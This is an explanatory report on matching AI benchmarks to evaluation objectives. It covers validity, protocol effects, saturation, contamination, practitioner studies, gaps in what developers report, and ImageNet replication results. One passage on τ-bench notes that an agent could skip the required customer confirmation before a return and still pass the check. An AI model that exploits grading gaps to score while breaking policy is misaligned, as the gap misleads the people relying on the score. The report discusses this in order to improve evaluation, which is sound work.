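# Choosing AI Benchmarks That Match the Purpose of an Evaluation

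## What a benchmark measures and what an evaluation is for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be arithmetic problems, science questions, software bugs or customer requests, and a benchmark can have anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred thousand of them. Developers report scores when they release a model, and companies and government agencies use those scores when deciding what to buy. Regulators have also begun to rely on benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

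The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove that gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. Benchmarks are still best suited to comparison, but many people who read a model's score want to know something else, such as whether the model can reason, is safe, or will do a particular job.

An evaluation is the wider work of gathering evidence about an AI system for some purpose. A benchmark is one tool for this. Others include expert review, user trials and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", though they suit organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources.

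### Tasks, scoring rule and protocol

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) separate three parts of GSM8K, a well-known set of mathematics problems: what its makers wanted to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task (short answers to grade-school word problems) and the scoring rule (the answer must match the reference exactly). Measurement researchers call the first of these the construct, meaning the ability or property that an evaluation is supposed to measure. The construct is an idea, so the files that someone can run contain only the tasks and the scoring rule.

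*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a more complex benchmark, set in customer service. It tests agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. The retail part has 115 tasks in an invented shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent receives the shop's written policy and fifteen tools, seven of which change the shop's records. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees.

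In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. Under her script, she asks how much each option would save and takes the one that saves more. Returning the bottle would save 54.04 and the exchange would save 41.64, so the correct outcome is the return.

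When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state, in which the bottle is marked for return, the refund is going to the right credit card, and nothing else has changed. It then searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check gives a 0 or a 1, and the program multiplies the two results, so an agent that explains everything well but refunds the wrong card scores 0.

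An agent can also score 1 even if it broke the rules. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but neither check tests for this, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip this step and pass. Courtesy doesn't affect the score either.

There is more than one way to combine the zeros and ones into a single number. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds six times, for an average of 75%. If someone picks two of the eight attempts at random, the chance that at least one succeeded is 96% (a measure called pass@2), and the chance that both did is 54% (pass^2). Pass@2 suits a programmer who can look at two drafts and keep the better one. A shop gets one attempt per customer and has many customers, so it needs the consistency that pass^2 measures. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on average,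 but its rate fell to about 25% when Yao and colleagues required success in all eight attempts.

A benchmark score also depends on the protocol, which is the settings under which someone runs the benchmark, including prompts, tools, number of attempts and grading. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% of 50 airline tasks from τ-bench in one configuration and 32% of the same tasks with its reasoning effort set to "High", using the same supporting software. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, solved 44% in both configurations. With only 50 tasks, some of this variation is chance, but the gap for Opus 4.1 is eleven tasks.

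Scores on simple question-and-answer tests vary less with setup, but they still vary. One model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depending on configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which cites work by the research organisation Epoch AI. A score is incomplete without its protocol because, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes, differences in setup and in access to the model make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

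### An objective: one construct, one decision

An evaluation objective names the construct being measured and the decision that the result will inform. NIST asks for both in its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, likewise tells evaluators in *Best Practice* to settle why they are testing before they choose a test.

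An imaginary online retailer wants a language model to handle refund requests. The model will read the customer's message, look up the order, apply the refund policy, pay or refuse the refund, and explain the outcome. The retailer has shortlisted three models. The construct it needs to measure is skill at resolving refund requests correctly under its own policy. It must decide which model to use and whether that model may pay refunds without staff approving each one.

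If either statement changes, the retailer needs a different evaluation. If it only wants to know whether last week's change to the instructions helped, a quick, rough score is enough (formative use). If it is deciding whether the system is good enough to pay refunds unsupervised (summative use), it needs to know about rare, expensive mistakes as well as average performance. If its main worry is fraud, the construct becomes resistance to customers who lie, and a test full of honest customers will not measure that, however many tasks it contains.

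### Validity, proxies, saturation and contamination

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, give the standard example of an evaluator who measures accuracy on maths problems and reports a finding about "mathematical reasoning". The two may be correlated, but someone has to show that they are. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

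Comparing rankings can provide such evidence, because two benchmarks that measure the same thing should put models in a similar order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark intended to measure bias, tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than the other bias benchmarks. The comparison with other bias benchmarks is uncertain evidence, since benchmarks that share a safety label often agree only weakly with each other. The result still matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that developers report for a new commercial model.

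External validity is the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds in real use. If an agent handles simulated customers well but fails with real ones, who send blurred photographs and change their minds, its test result has low external validity. A test may measure rule-following well inside an invented shop and still be a poor guide to rule-following in a real one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

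A proxy is something easier to measure that stands in for what an evaluator wants to know. For example, a retailer might count refund cases closed without human help because it cannot easily count customers whose problem was solved. Proxies are unavoidable, and automatic grading encourages them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the decision to automate pushes evaluators towards constructs that a machine can easily score.

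A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close together that it no longer separates them. If five models all score between 97% and 98% on a few hundred questions, their order is mostly noise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, divided the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by the expected noise, and rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on how they estimated the noise. Their formula treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100, so that test size does not dominate the result. With the full item count, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five categories, although their order from least to most saturated changes little. On a valid test, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, even though the test is no longer useful for choosing among them.

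Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model (one not yet trained to be an assistant). The researchers gave the model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. It produced other questions from the same test with their reference answers, reproducing 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17. The 91 is therefore not good evidence of the model's ability, but neither is the 17, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems unaided.

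### Three ways a benchmark can bear on an objective

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes three ways a benchmark can relate to an objective, and each needs a different kind of support.

A benchmark can measure the construct directly, using tasks that are samples of it. The evaluator then has to ask whether the tasks cover enough of the construct and whether their format resembles the intended use. For the refund retailer, the nearest public candidate is τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes its retail set as 114 tasks on returns, exchanges, cancellations and order changes, each with a written policy and an annotated solution. The set directly measures the handling of retail requests under the benchmark's policy. This is close to the retailer's construct but not identical, because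 the retailer's construct includes its own policy.

A benchmark can instead be conceptually related to the objective. GSM8K contains no refunds, but it tests the multi-step arithmetic needed to calculate a partial refund on a discounted order, and a model that cannot do grade-school arithmetic will get some of these refunds wrong. People who know the work have to judge whether this argument justifies using the benchmark. They might reply that arithmetic seldom causes refund errors and that misreading the policy causes them more often.

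The third possibility is that a benchmark predicts an outcome of interest, such as the share of refunds that staff later have to reverse. The tasks need not resemble refunds, as long as models with higher scores have had fewer reversals. Establishing this requires scores and outcomes for a reasonable number of models in conditions like the retailer's. A company deploying its first model has no such data of its own, so for now it can only use someone else's or do without.

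The same benchmark can relate differently to different evaluation targets. GSM8K directly measures accuracy on grade-school word problems, is conceptually related to refund calculations, and may or may not predict how well a model handles reversed refunds.

### The unchecked step

The common mistake with benchmarks is to use a score obtained for one question to answer another without checking that it applies. Suppose the retailer's purchasing manager sees that one model leads another by six points on GPQA-Diamond and picks the leader to handle refunds. The lead may be real, although configuration alone produced a six-point spread in a single model's scores on that test. Even if it is real, the manager has no reason to think that skill with graduate-level science questions separates good refund agents from bad ones.

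Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made an early and influential version of this complaint in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They criticized benchmarks such as ImageNet for pictures and GLUE for English text, which researchers had come to treat as measures of general ability. They compared such a benchmark to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, arguing that any finite collection reflects somebody's selection, even if more is added to it. They wanted benchmarks to return to concrete, well-scoped tasks.

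Even a well-scoped benchmark does not remove the unchecked step. Suppose the manager replaces GPQA-Diamond with τ²-bench, finds a model that solves 90% of the retail tasks, and concludes that it will handle 90% of the company's refunds correctly. τ²-bench is a much better choice, but the conclusion still assumes that the company's policy is no harder to apply than the benchmark's, that real customers behave like simulated ones, and that an agent that passes a task once will pass it again.

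## How teams choose benchmarks in practice

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who build and buy AI systems. Most of these people know they can't judge from a public score whether a system will do their particular job. Many still rely on the same few public tests, often because of habit, cost or what competitors publish.

### Comparing models and ruling them out

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviewers asked how each person found benchmarks, which ones they had used recently and what decisions had followed.

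People in all three groups used benchmarks for relative comparison. They wanted to know whether a new version of a model beat the old one, or whether an added feature had made the model worse.

Teams stopped a model because of a low score more often than they released one because of a high score. A research engineer described a very poor result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist who built safety tests for a product recalled colleagues looking for a mistake after scores dropped, sometimes late at night before a release. A software developer said he had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. But when Hardy and colleagues labelled the transcripts by theme, they marked ten passages in which a benchmark result directly decided something, fourteen in which it influenced a decision and two in which it had no influence.

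Teams can reasonably treat low scores as more decisive than high ones if the benchmark tests something the job requires. The refund retailer can reject a model that fails at grade-school arithmetic without knowing anything else about it, but a model that passes may still be unsuitable for other reasons. This reasoning doesn't apply to a benchmark unrelated to the job, such as GPQA-Diamond. A low score can also come from the test protocol, as the two very different airline results for Claude Opus 4.1 suggest.

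The groups valued better scores differently. In research, a better score counted as success in itself, and one team lead said that a paper whose method does not beat the benchmark will not get published. Product and policy staff needed to know whether a model was good enough, which they could not learn by comparing it with another model. They often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, even those their own organisations had built. Some then built better benchmarks, and others read the model outputs by hand.

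A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is a poor way to judge which of two people is healthier. If he is right, a single score is also a poor basis for ranking two companies' models, though most of the interviewees were comfortable using one that way.

Teams that run AI agents are similarly reluctant to rely on benchmarks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Fifteen of the interviewed teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The other five built their own benchmarks. Teams chose a model by trying the strongest ones available to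 them on the task itself. Some kept old models running because a newer, more capable model could break an agent tuned to its predecessor. Pan and colleagues attribute the absence of benchmarks to a shortage of suitable ones and the difficulty of making more, so these teams may not object to benchmarks in principle.

### How buyers use scores

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers (CIOs) as evidence that companies now routinely consider benchmark scores when they select models. The survey report, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a more limited role for the scores. It found that buyers use outside rankings as a first filter, such as those on LM Arena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes between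 pairs of answers. Buyers then run trials, test the models on their own data and ask employees what they think. One buyer said that most models now do most tasks well enough, so price matters more than it did.

A first filter can still greatly affect the final choice, because the models it removes never reach the trial. If the retailer shortlists the top three models on a general leaderboard, even a careful trial will compare only those three, and a cheaper model that applies refund policies well may already have been excluded.

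Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 people across the City of Amsterdam's organisation, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even technical staff were unfamiliar with well-known tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and struggled to say what a score meant for their own project. Interviewees said raw scores would make them more inclined to choose the highest-scoring model and ignore others that might work equally well in practice and fit the city's values better.

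The city responded by publishing an overview that converts quality scores into ratings from one to five and lists them beside bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. No model ranked first on every measure. Coarse ratings discourage people from reading meaning into a one-point gap between quality scores, but a civil servant cannot tell from them whether the underlying test resembles drafting a letter to a resident.

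### How teams choose metrics

Choosing a benchmark includes choosing a metric, the formula that turns a system's output into a score. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) studied how people who work on text-generating systems choose metrics, through 18 interviews and a survey with 61 respondents. In the survey, 54% agreed that it is good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. When asked about their own practice, 57% said they always or often used metrics that other people had developed for other tasks. One interviewee's team, for example, scored language models with BLEU, a metric for machine translation.

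Using many metrics can be sensible. One interviewee did so because every metric had faults and none covered everything the others did. But this becomes risky when the team hasn't decided beforehand which results would count as success. Suppose a change to a system has no real effect, and each of 20 independent metrics has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the figure, but a team that reports whichever metric improved will still often report an improvement that is only luck.

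Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, asked similar questions at Microsoft. They interviewed 26 people and emailed a survey to 12,878, of whom 332 replied. Only 182 answered the part on language models. In that part, 46.5% agreed that metric selection tends to be ad hoc, and 31.2% agreed that many teams rely on well-known metrics without considering whether they fit the use case. These figures show how many respondents recognised each problem, not how many teams have it. Somewhat reassuringly, 57% had tried defining their own metrics with colleagues and subject experts, and nearly all of them found it useful.

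Later work has misreported these numbers. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) report that Microsoft teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but in the original source, 76.6% was the share of respondents who reported spending manual effort.

### Who took part, and when

| Study | Participants | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 interviews and 61 survey responses, about half from academics | Published 2022 |
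| Nahar and colleagues | 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, all at Microsoft | Published 2024 |
| Hardy and colleagues | 19 interviews in the United States | September 2024 |
| Wang and colleagues (CIO survey) | 100 CIOs, plus conversations with over two dozen buyers | To May 2025 |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 teams and 306 survey responses, 86 on deployed systems | April to November 2025 |
| Samson and colleagues | 18 interviews in one city's organisation | Published 2026 |

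The samples are small, and most of the researchers recruited participants through their own networks or relied on volunteers. Participants described their own work, and people prefer to sound careful when they do. The Microsoft survey had a response rate below 3%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a repeat of Andreessen Horowitz's CIO survey and is mainly about adoption and spending. Wang, Kahl and Xu disclose that the firm invests in OpenAI, that the sample was not random and that it may over-represent companies with advanced AI programmes.

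The age of the evidence is also a problem. The 2024 interviews date from the time of GPT-4o, and *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) notes that interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents. The 20 interviews by Pan and colleagues partly fill that gap, but they too are now a year old. The percentages have probably changed since then. The reasons people gave for their choices are more useful because they depend less on which models were current.

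### Why the match is often poor

Teams sometimes choose a benchmark because it is widely used. Hardy and colleagues marked six passages in which someone chose a benchmark for this reason, and one in which someone chose it because it was well designed. A doctoral student listed three tests that anyone evaluating a language model will run "because everyone uses them", though he did not think they had any inherent value. Running the same tests as rivals does let a team compare its scores with theirs.

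But a benchmark can be widely used without anyone having checked its tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including ones commonly used across five recent model releases. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, such as wrong reference answers or tests that reject correct solutions. The agent also makes errors. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, 58% of its findings closely matched faults that the maintainers had identified independently, although some of the rest were real faults they had missed. Removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models.

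Teams may also choose a benchmark because their evaluation software already includes it. The software can run some tests immediately, while others take days of engineering to set up. At Microsoft, 43.1% of respondents agreed that teams depend too heavily on existing evaluation infrastructure that does not suit every use. One engineer there described another team's dashboard that nobody on her own team fully understood and that sometimes had no data for weeks. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 55% of respondents put existing standards and practices among the three considerations that most guided their evaluations, 36% included the availability of datasets and metrics, and 29% included performance in deployed settings. This evidence is indirect because it shows that tools and habits limit what people evaluate, but not how often a team runs a test simply because the software includes it.

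Cost also pushes teams toward less informative benchmarks. Reiter observes in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that many evaluators use HumanEval's short programming problems even though they would learn more from SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software projects but is complex and expensive to run. Teams can also use cheap tests to decide which systems get an expensive one. In a survey by Zhou and colleagues, 47% of respondents who paid online workers to judge outputs said they always or often did so only for systems that had first done well on automatic metrics. Those teams could miss a system that people like but that scores poorly on the metrics.

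To compare more than 30 models on factual accuracy, the Amsterdam team used MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, both of which exist in machine-translated Dutch. To save computation, it estimated each score from 100 selected questions. If 100 questions are drawn at random, a model that gets 80% right has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Careful selection is meant to reduce that error, but small differences between models are still harder to trust than they would be with the full benchmarks. This may be acceptable for a rating on a five-point scale, but not for a decision that depends on a difference of two percentage points.

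Machine grading narrows the choice further. Reiter, who works on patient-support AI, has repeatedly seen models write things that would upset patients. Few benchmarks test for this, and he argues that the lack of tests makes avoiding such text seem unimportant, which reduces interest in building tests. τ-bench has a similar gap, since an agent's courtesy does not affect its score.

However, tests with simple, checkable answers tend to be better made. In the automated audit, 13.2% of mathematics tasks had major faults, compared with 41.5% of medical tasks and 42.2% of tasks on safety and alignment. A team that wants a dependable score therefore has a good reason to choose mathematics, even if it set out to learn about something else.

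Some benchmarks are more useful for announcing a model than for deciding whether to buy one. Ganhotra describes coding scores as standard in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings, where a single number is easy to present next to a rival's. A venture capitalist told Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". Developers sometimes publish scores they have doubts about. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's of Claude Opus 4.7 both reported scores on public coding benchmarks with footnotes about possible memorization.

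Announced results from a private benchmark are even harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark and that GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but it gave no results for other companies' models and did not say what the benchmark contained. Academic researchers also evaluate models to publish the results. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 77% of respondents said that one goal of their evaluation was to report results in a paper, which favours metrics that reviewers already know.

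The remaining cause is that nobody wrote down an objective before choosing a benchmark. At Microsoft, 29.6% of survey respondents agreed that a lack of specification was a problem, meaning people could not agree on what counted as a bug. When Zhou and colleagues asked interviewees which qualities they wanted in a system, some named a metric. One wanted a good text generator and judged it by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Without a separate definition of "good", the team could not check whether perplexity was the right measure.

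Before choosing tests, the city of Amsterdam asked a board of nine internal experts what mattered to them. The members said they could accept a model that failed to answer, provided it was honest about its limits. The city therefore tested honesty separately from factual accuracy. It found that models with high accuracy did not necessarily score well on honesty, which a standard knowledge test would not have shown.

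A team that writes down an objective must still decide whose priorities it should reflect. The board rated inclusion highest, defining it as consistent treatment of people regardless of characteristics such as gender or origin. When the team asked users of the city's internal chatbot similar questions, the 429 who replied placed quality and factual accuracy far ahead of inclusion.

### What developers report and leave out

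Buyers who don't run their own tests depend on what developers publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, along with 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They scored each source's detail on seven topics from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the result in context). Many release reports had nothing on a given topic.

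| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it (of 186) |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 |
| Financial cost | 100 |
| Environmental cost | 109 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 |
| Privacy | 154 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 171 |

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and outside studies averaged 2.64. The comparison favors the outside studies because Reuel and colleagues found them by searching for work on these topics. An outside study that covered none of the topics would not have entered the sample, whereas a release report counted whether or not it mentioned them. The scores also measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, so a detailed account of a bad test can score a 3. The counts of missing topics are more reliable than these averages.

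To find out why topics were missing, the researchers also interviewed ten people at model developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because it has become a touchy subject and they do not want to look bad. Consistent with that account, environmental reporting was more common in earlier years and fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so difficulty alone cannot explain its absence. By contrast, evaluators still lack reliable methods for assessing privacy and labour. Sensitive content received the most consistent attention, and interviewees said this was because it is easier to measure than the other topics and companies fear for their reputations.

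A buyer cannot tell from a missing score whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that providers can publish only the benchmarks on which their models do well. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing a released model for bias or unequal performance, but its answers won't show them how much electricity its training used or how its developer treated the people who labelled the data. Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluation of those workers' conditions.

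## The case for public benchmarks as a guide to direction

A buyer who distrusts a developer's score on a public benchmark can rerun the test, because anyone can download the tasks and the scoring rule. Outsiders have used this access to find leaked GSM8K answers in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and faulty tasks in widely used tests. They could not have done either with OpenAI's private Expert-SWE. Public benchmarks also save work, since one team builds the tasks and thousands of others reuse them. A small university group can compare its model with a large company's if both use the same protocol.

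Supporters also argue that shared tests have driven progress in AI for decades. Computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), he asks why benchmarking worked despite its flaws, and he summarizes his answer in an essay of the same title. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, do whatever they like with the training set, and compete for the best result on the test set. Statisticians advised locking the test set away, since people who keep seeing their scores can tune their models to it. Researchers instead put their test sets online and reused them for years.

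Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, gives two examples of shared tests influencing AI research. In 1987, a speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the most advanced AI systems could not beat simpler statistical methods, and funding for AI fell. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a photograph, and many researchers turned to neural networks. Both benchmarks were useful because they showed which approach was ahead.

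Tests that need little compute also let researchers try more ideas. CIFAR-10 contains tiny, blurry pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. According to Hardt's essay, researchers often tried a new network design on CIFAR-10 first and moved it to ImageNet, which needs much more compute, only if it looked promising. This worked because the designs that did better on CIFAR-10 mostly did better on ImageNet too.

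Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks, including that they invite gaming, reproduce social biases, depend on poorly treated data labellers and favour large companies. He also admits that their success has only been observed in hindsight. Nobody can rerun the 2010s without ImageNet, and computers became much faster in the same years, so the history can't show how much of the progress came from benchmarks. Studies that rebuild a benchmark and check whether its ranking holds are better evidence.

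### Direction and readiness

Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on both the interview study by Hardy and colleagues and the saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues, thinks that defenders and critics of benchmarks are often discussing different uses of the same number. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo compares the first use to a compass. Developers use the score to tell whether a new version is better than the old one, so the better version has to score higher, but the score itself can be too high or too low. The second use is to certify that a system is ready for some purpose. The score itself then has to be accurate, because someone will compare it with a standard.

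The philosopher Michael Scriven drew a similar distinction in 1967 when writing about how to evaluate school curricula. Formative evaluation helps people improve something while they are still developing it. Summative evaluation is done at the end to determine whether it works. Koyejo regards the compass as everyday formative evaluation and the certificate as the most demanding kind of summative evaluation.

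He suggests asking who will act on any given score and whether they will read it as a ranking or as a level. The answers give four cases for the refund system.

| Who acts on the score | Read as a ranking | Read as a level |
|---|---|---|
| The team building the refund system | Did last week's change to the instructions help? | Does the system pass the team's own 95% threshold? |
| Someone outside the team who must decide whether to trust it | Which of the three shortlisted models came first? | May the system pay refunds without staff approval? |

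Formative use is usually in the top left and summative use in the bottom right, although which standard applies depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Koyejo is mainly concerned that people move a number from one case to another without gathering the evidence the new use requires. For instance, a developer might use τ²-bench to choose between two training methods and then put the winner's score in a sales presentation.

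The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A developer who misreads a score during development may chase an improvement that isn't real and waste a training run. If someone wrongly approves a system, the harm usually falls on its users, who had no part in the measurement. A company can reduce this risk by running a trial before it commits. Koyejo points out that regulators are less able to do this, and that companies will optimize for whatever threshold a rule contains.

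His distinction is a good defence of benchmarks in the top-left case, but it is less clear whether it applies to the bottom-left case. A retailer choosing among three models needs only a ranking, but it needs that ranking for its own refunds. Whether it can use a public benchmark's ranking depends on how much rankings change from one test to another.

### Fresh test sets for old benchmarks

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known check. By then researchers had been tuning models to the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years, and many suspected that the newest models had learned the quirks of those images.

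The team built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as it could. For ImageNet, it collected photographs from Flickr, the image-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and considered only those uploaded in a similar period to the originals. It showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who picked out the ones that contained a given object, such as a particular breed of dog. At least ten workers saw each photograph. The share who picked it, called its selection frequency, roughly measures how obvious the object is. The team then chose 10,000 new photographs with selection frequencies similar to the originals', removed labelling errors by hand, and ran existing models on them.

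Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The order of the models barely changed, as a selection of the ImageNet results shows.

| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
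| AlexNet (the 2012 winner) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |

The changes at the top of the ranking mean little, because PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied on the new one, where each score has a margin of error of about one point.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only a point or two. If researchers had over-tuned their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning, but they lost slightly less. On ImageNet, new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a lead of ten points on the old test became a lead of about eleven on the new one. This leaves the third explanation, that the new images were harder, although the pattern does not rule out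 over-tuning that lowered every model's score by the same amount.

In a further experiment, the team drew three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how obvious the objects were. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set with the least obvious objects and 3.2 points on the middle set, and rose by 2.1 points on the set with the most obvious objects. The choice of photographs therefore moved the average by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks developed after AlexNet. When the team plotted new scores against old ones, the models stayed close to a straight line on all three sets.

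Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later remeasured the selection frequencies in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and found that the matching had introduced a statistical bias. Correcting for it explained all but about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop. The correction concerns the size of the drop, and it makes the accuracy level look even more dependent on how people choose the images.

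### Why a harder test can keep the order

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can fall while the order stays the same. They stress that it is an illustration and may not be the true explanation. Each image *i* has a difficulty τᵢ and each model *j* has a skill sⱼ. The chance that the model gets the image right is Φ(sⱼ − τᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the difficulties on a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy on the whole test is

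accuracy = Φ((sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers every model's accuracy. But μ and σ are the same for all models, so the model with more skill always scores higher. For example, on a test with a mean difficulty of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, two models with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86% and 76%. If the mean difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 76% and 64%. The order is the same, and the gap is slightly wider.

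The result depends on the assumption that one number describes a model's skill. If one model is better at dogs and another at trucks, a test with more trucks can reverse their ranking.

For image models, the assumption seems to have been roughly right. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmarks' main contribution to science is their rankings, not the scores themselves.

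In that experiment, a higher score meant a better design because every design learned from the same training images. Language models, however, learn from different collections of text, which their developers often keep secret, so one model may have had far more practice than another at the kind of question on the test.

### Practising for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much it matters whether a model was trained on the type of task a benchmark uses. They distinguish such training from contamination and do not regard it as cheating. A developer can, for example, add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to a model's training data without including any from the test.

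Researchers ran 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and divided them into those from before and after November 2023. Around that date, developers began to report adding question-and-answer data to training, or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers estimated how accuracy rises with the computing power used in training and found that, at the same level of computing power, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

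Next, they gave every model the same additional training (fine-tuning) before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples to prepare for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which shrank the newer models' lead to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from chance.

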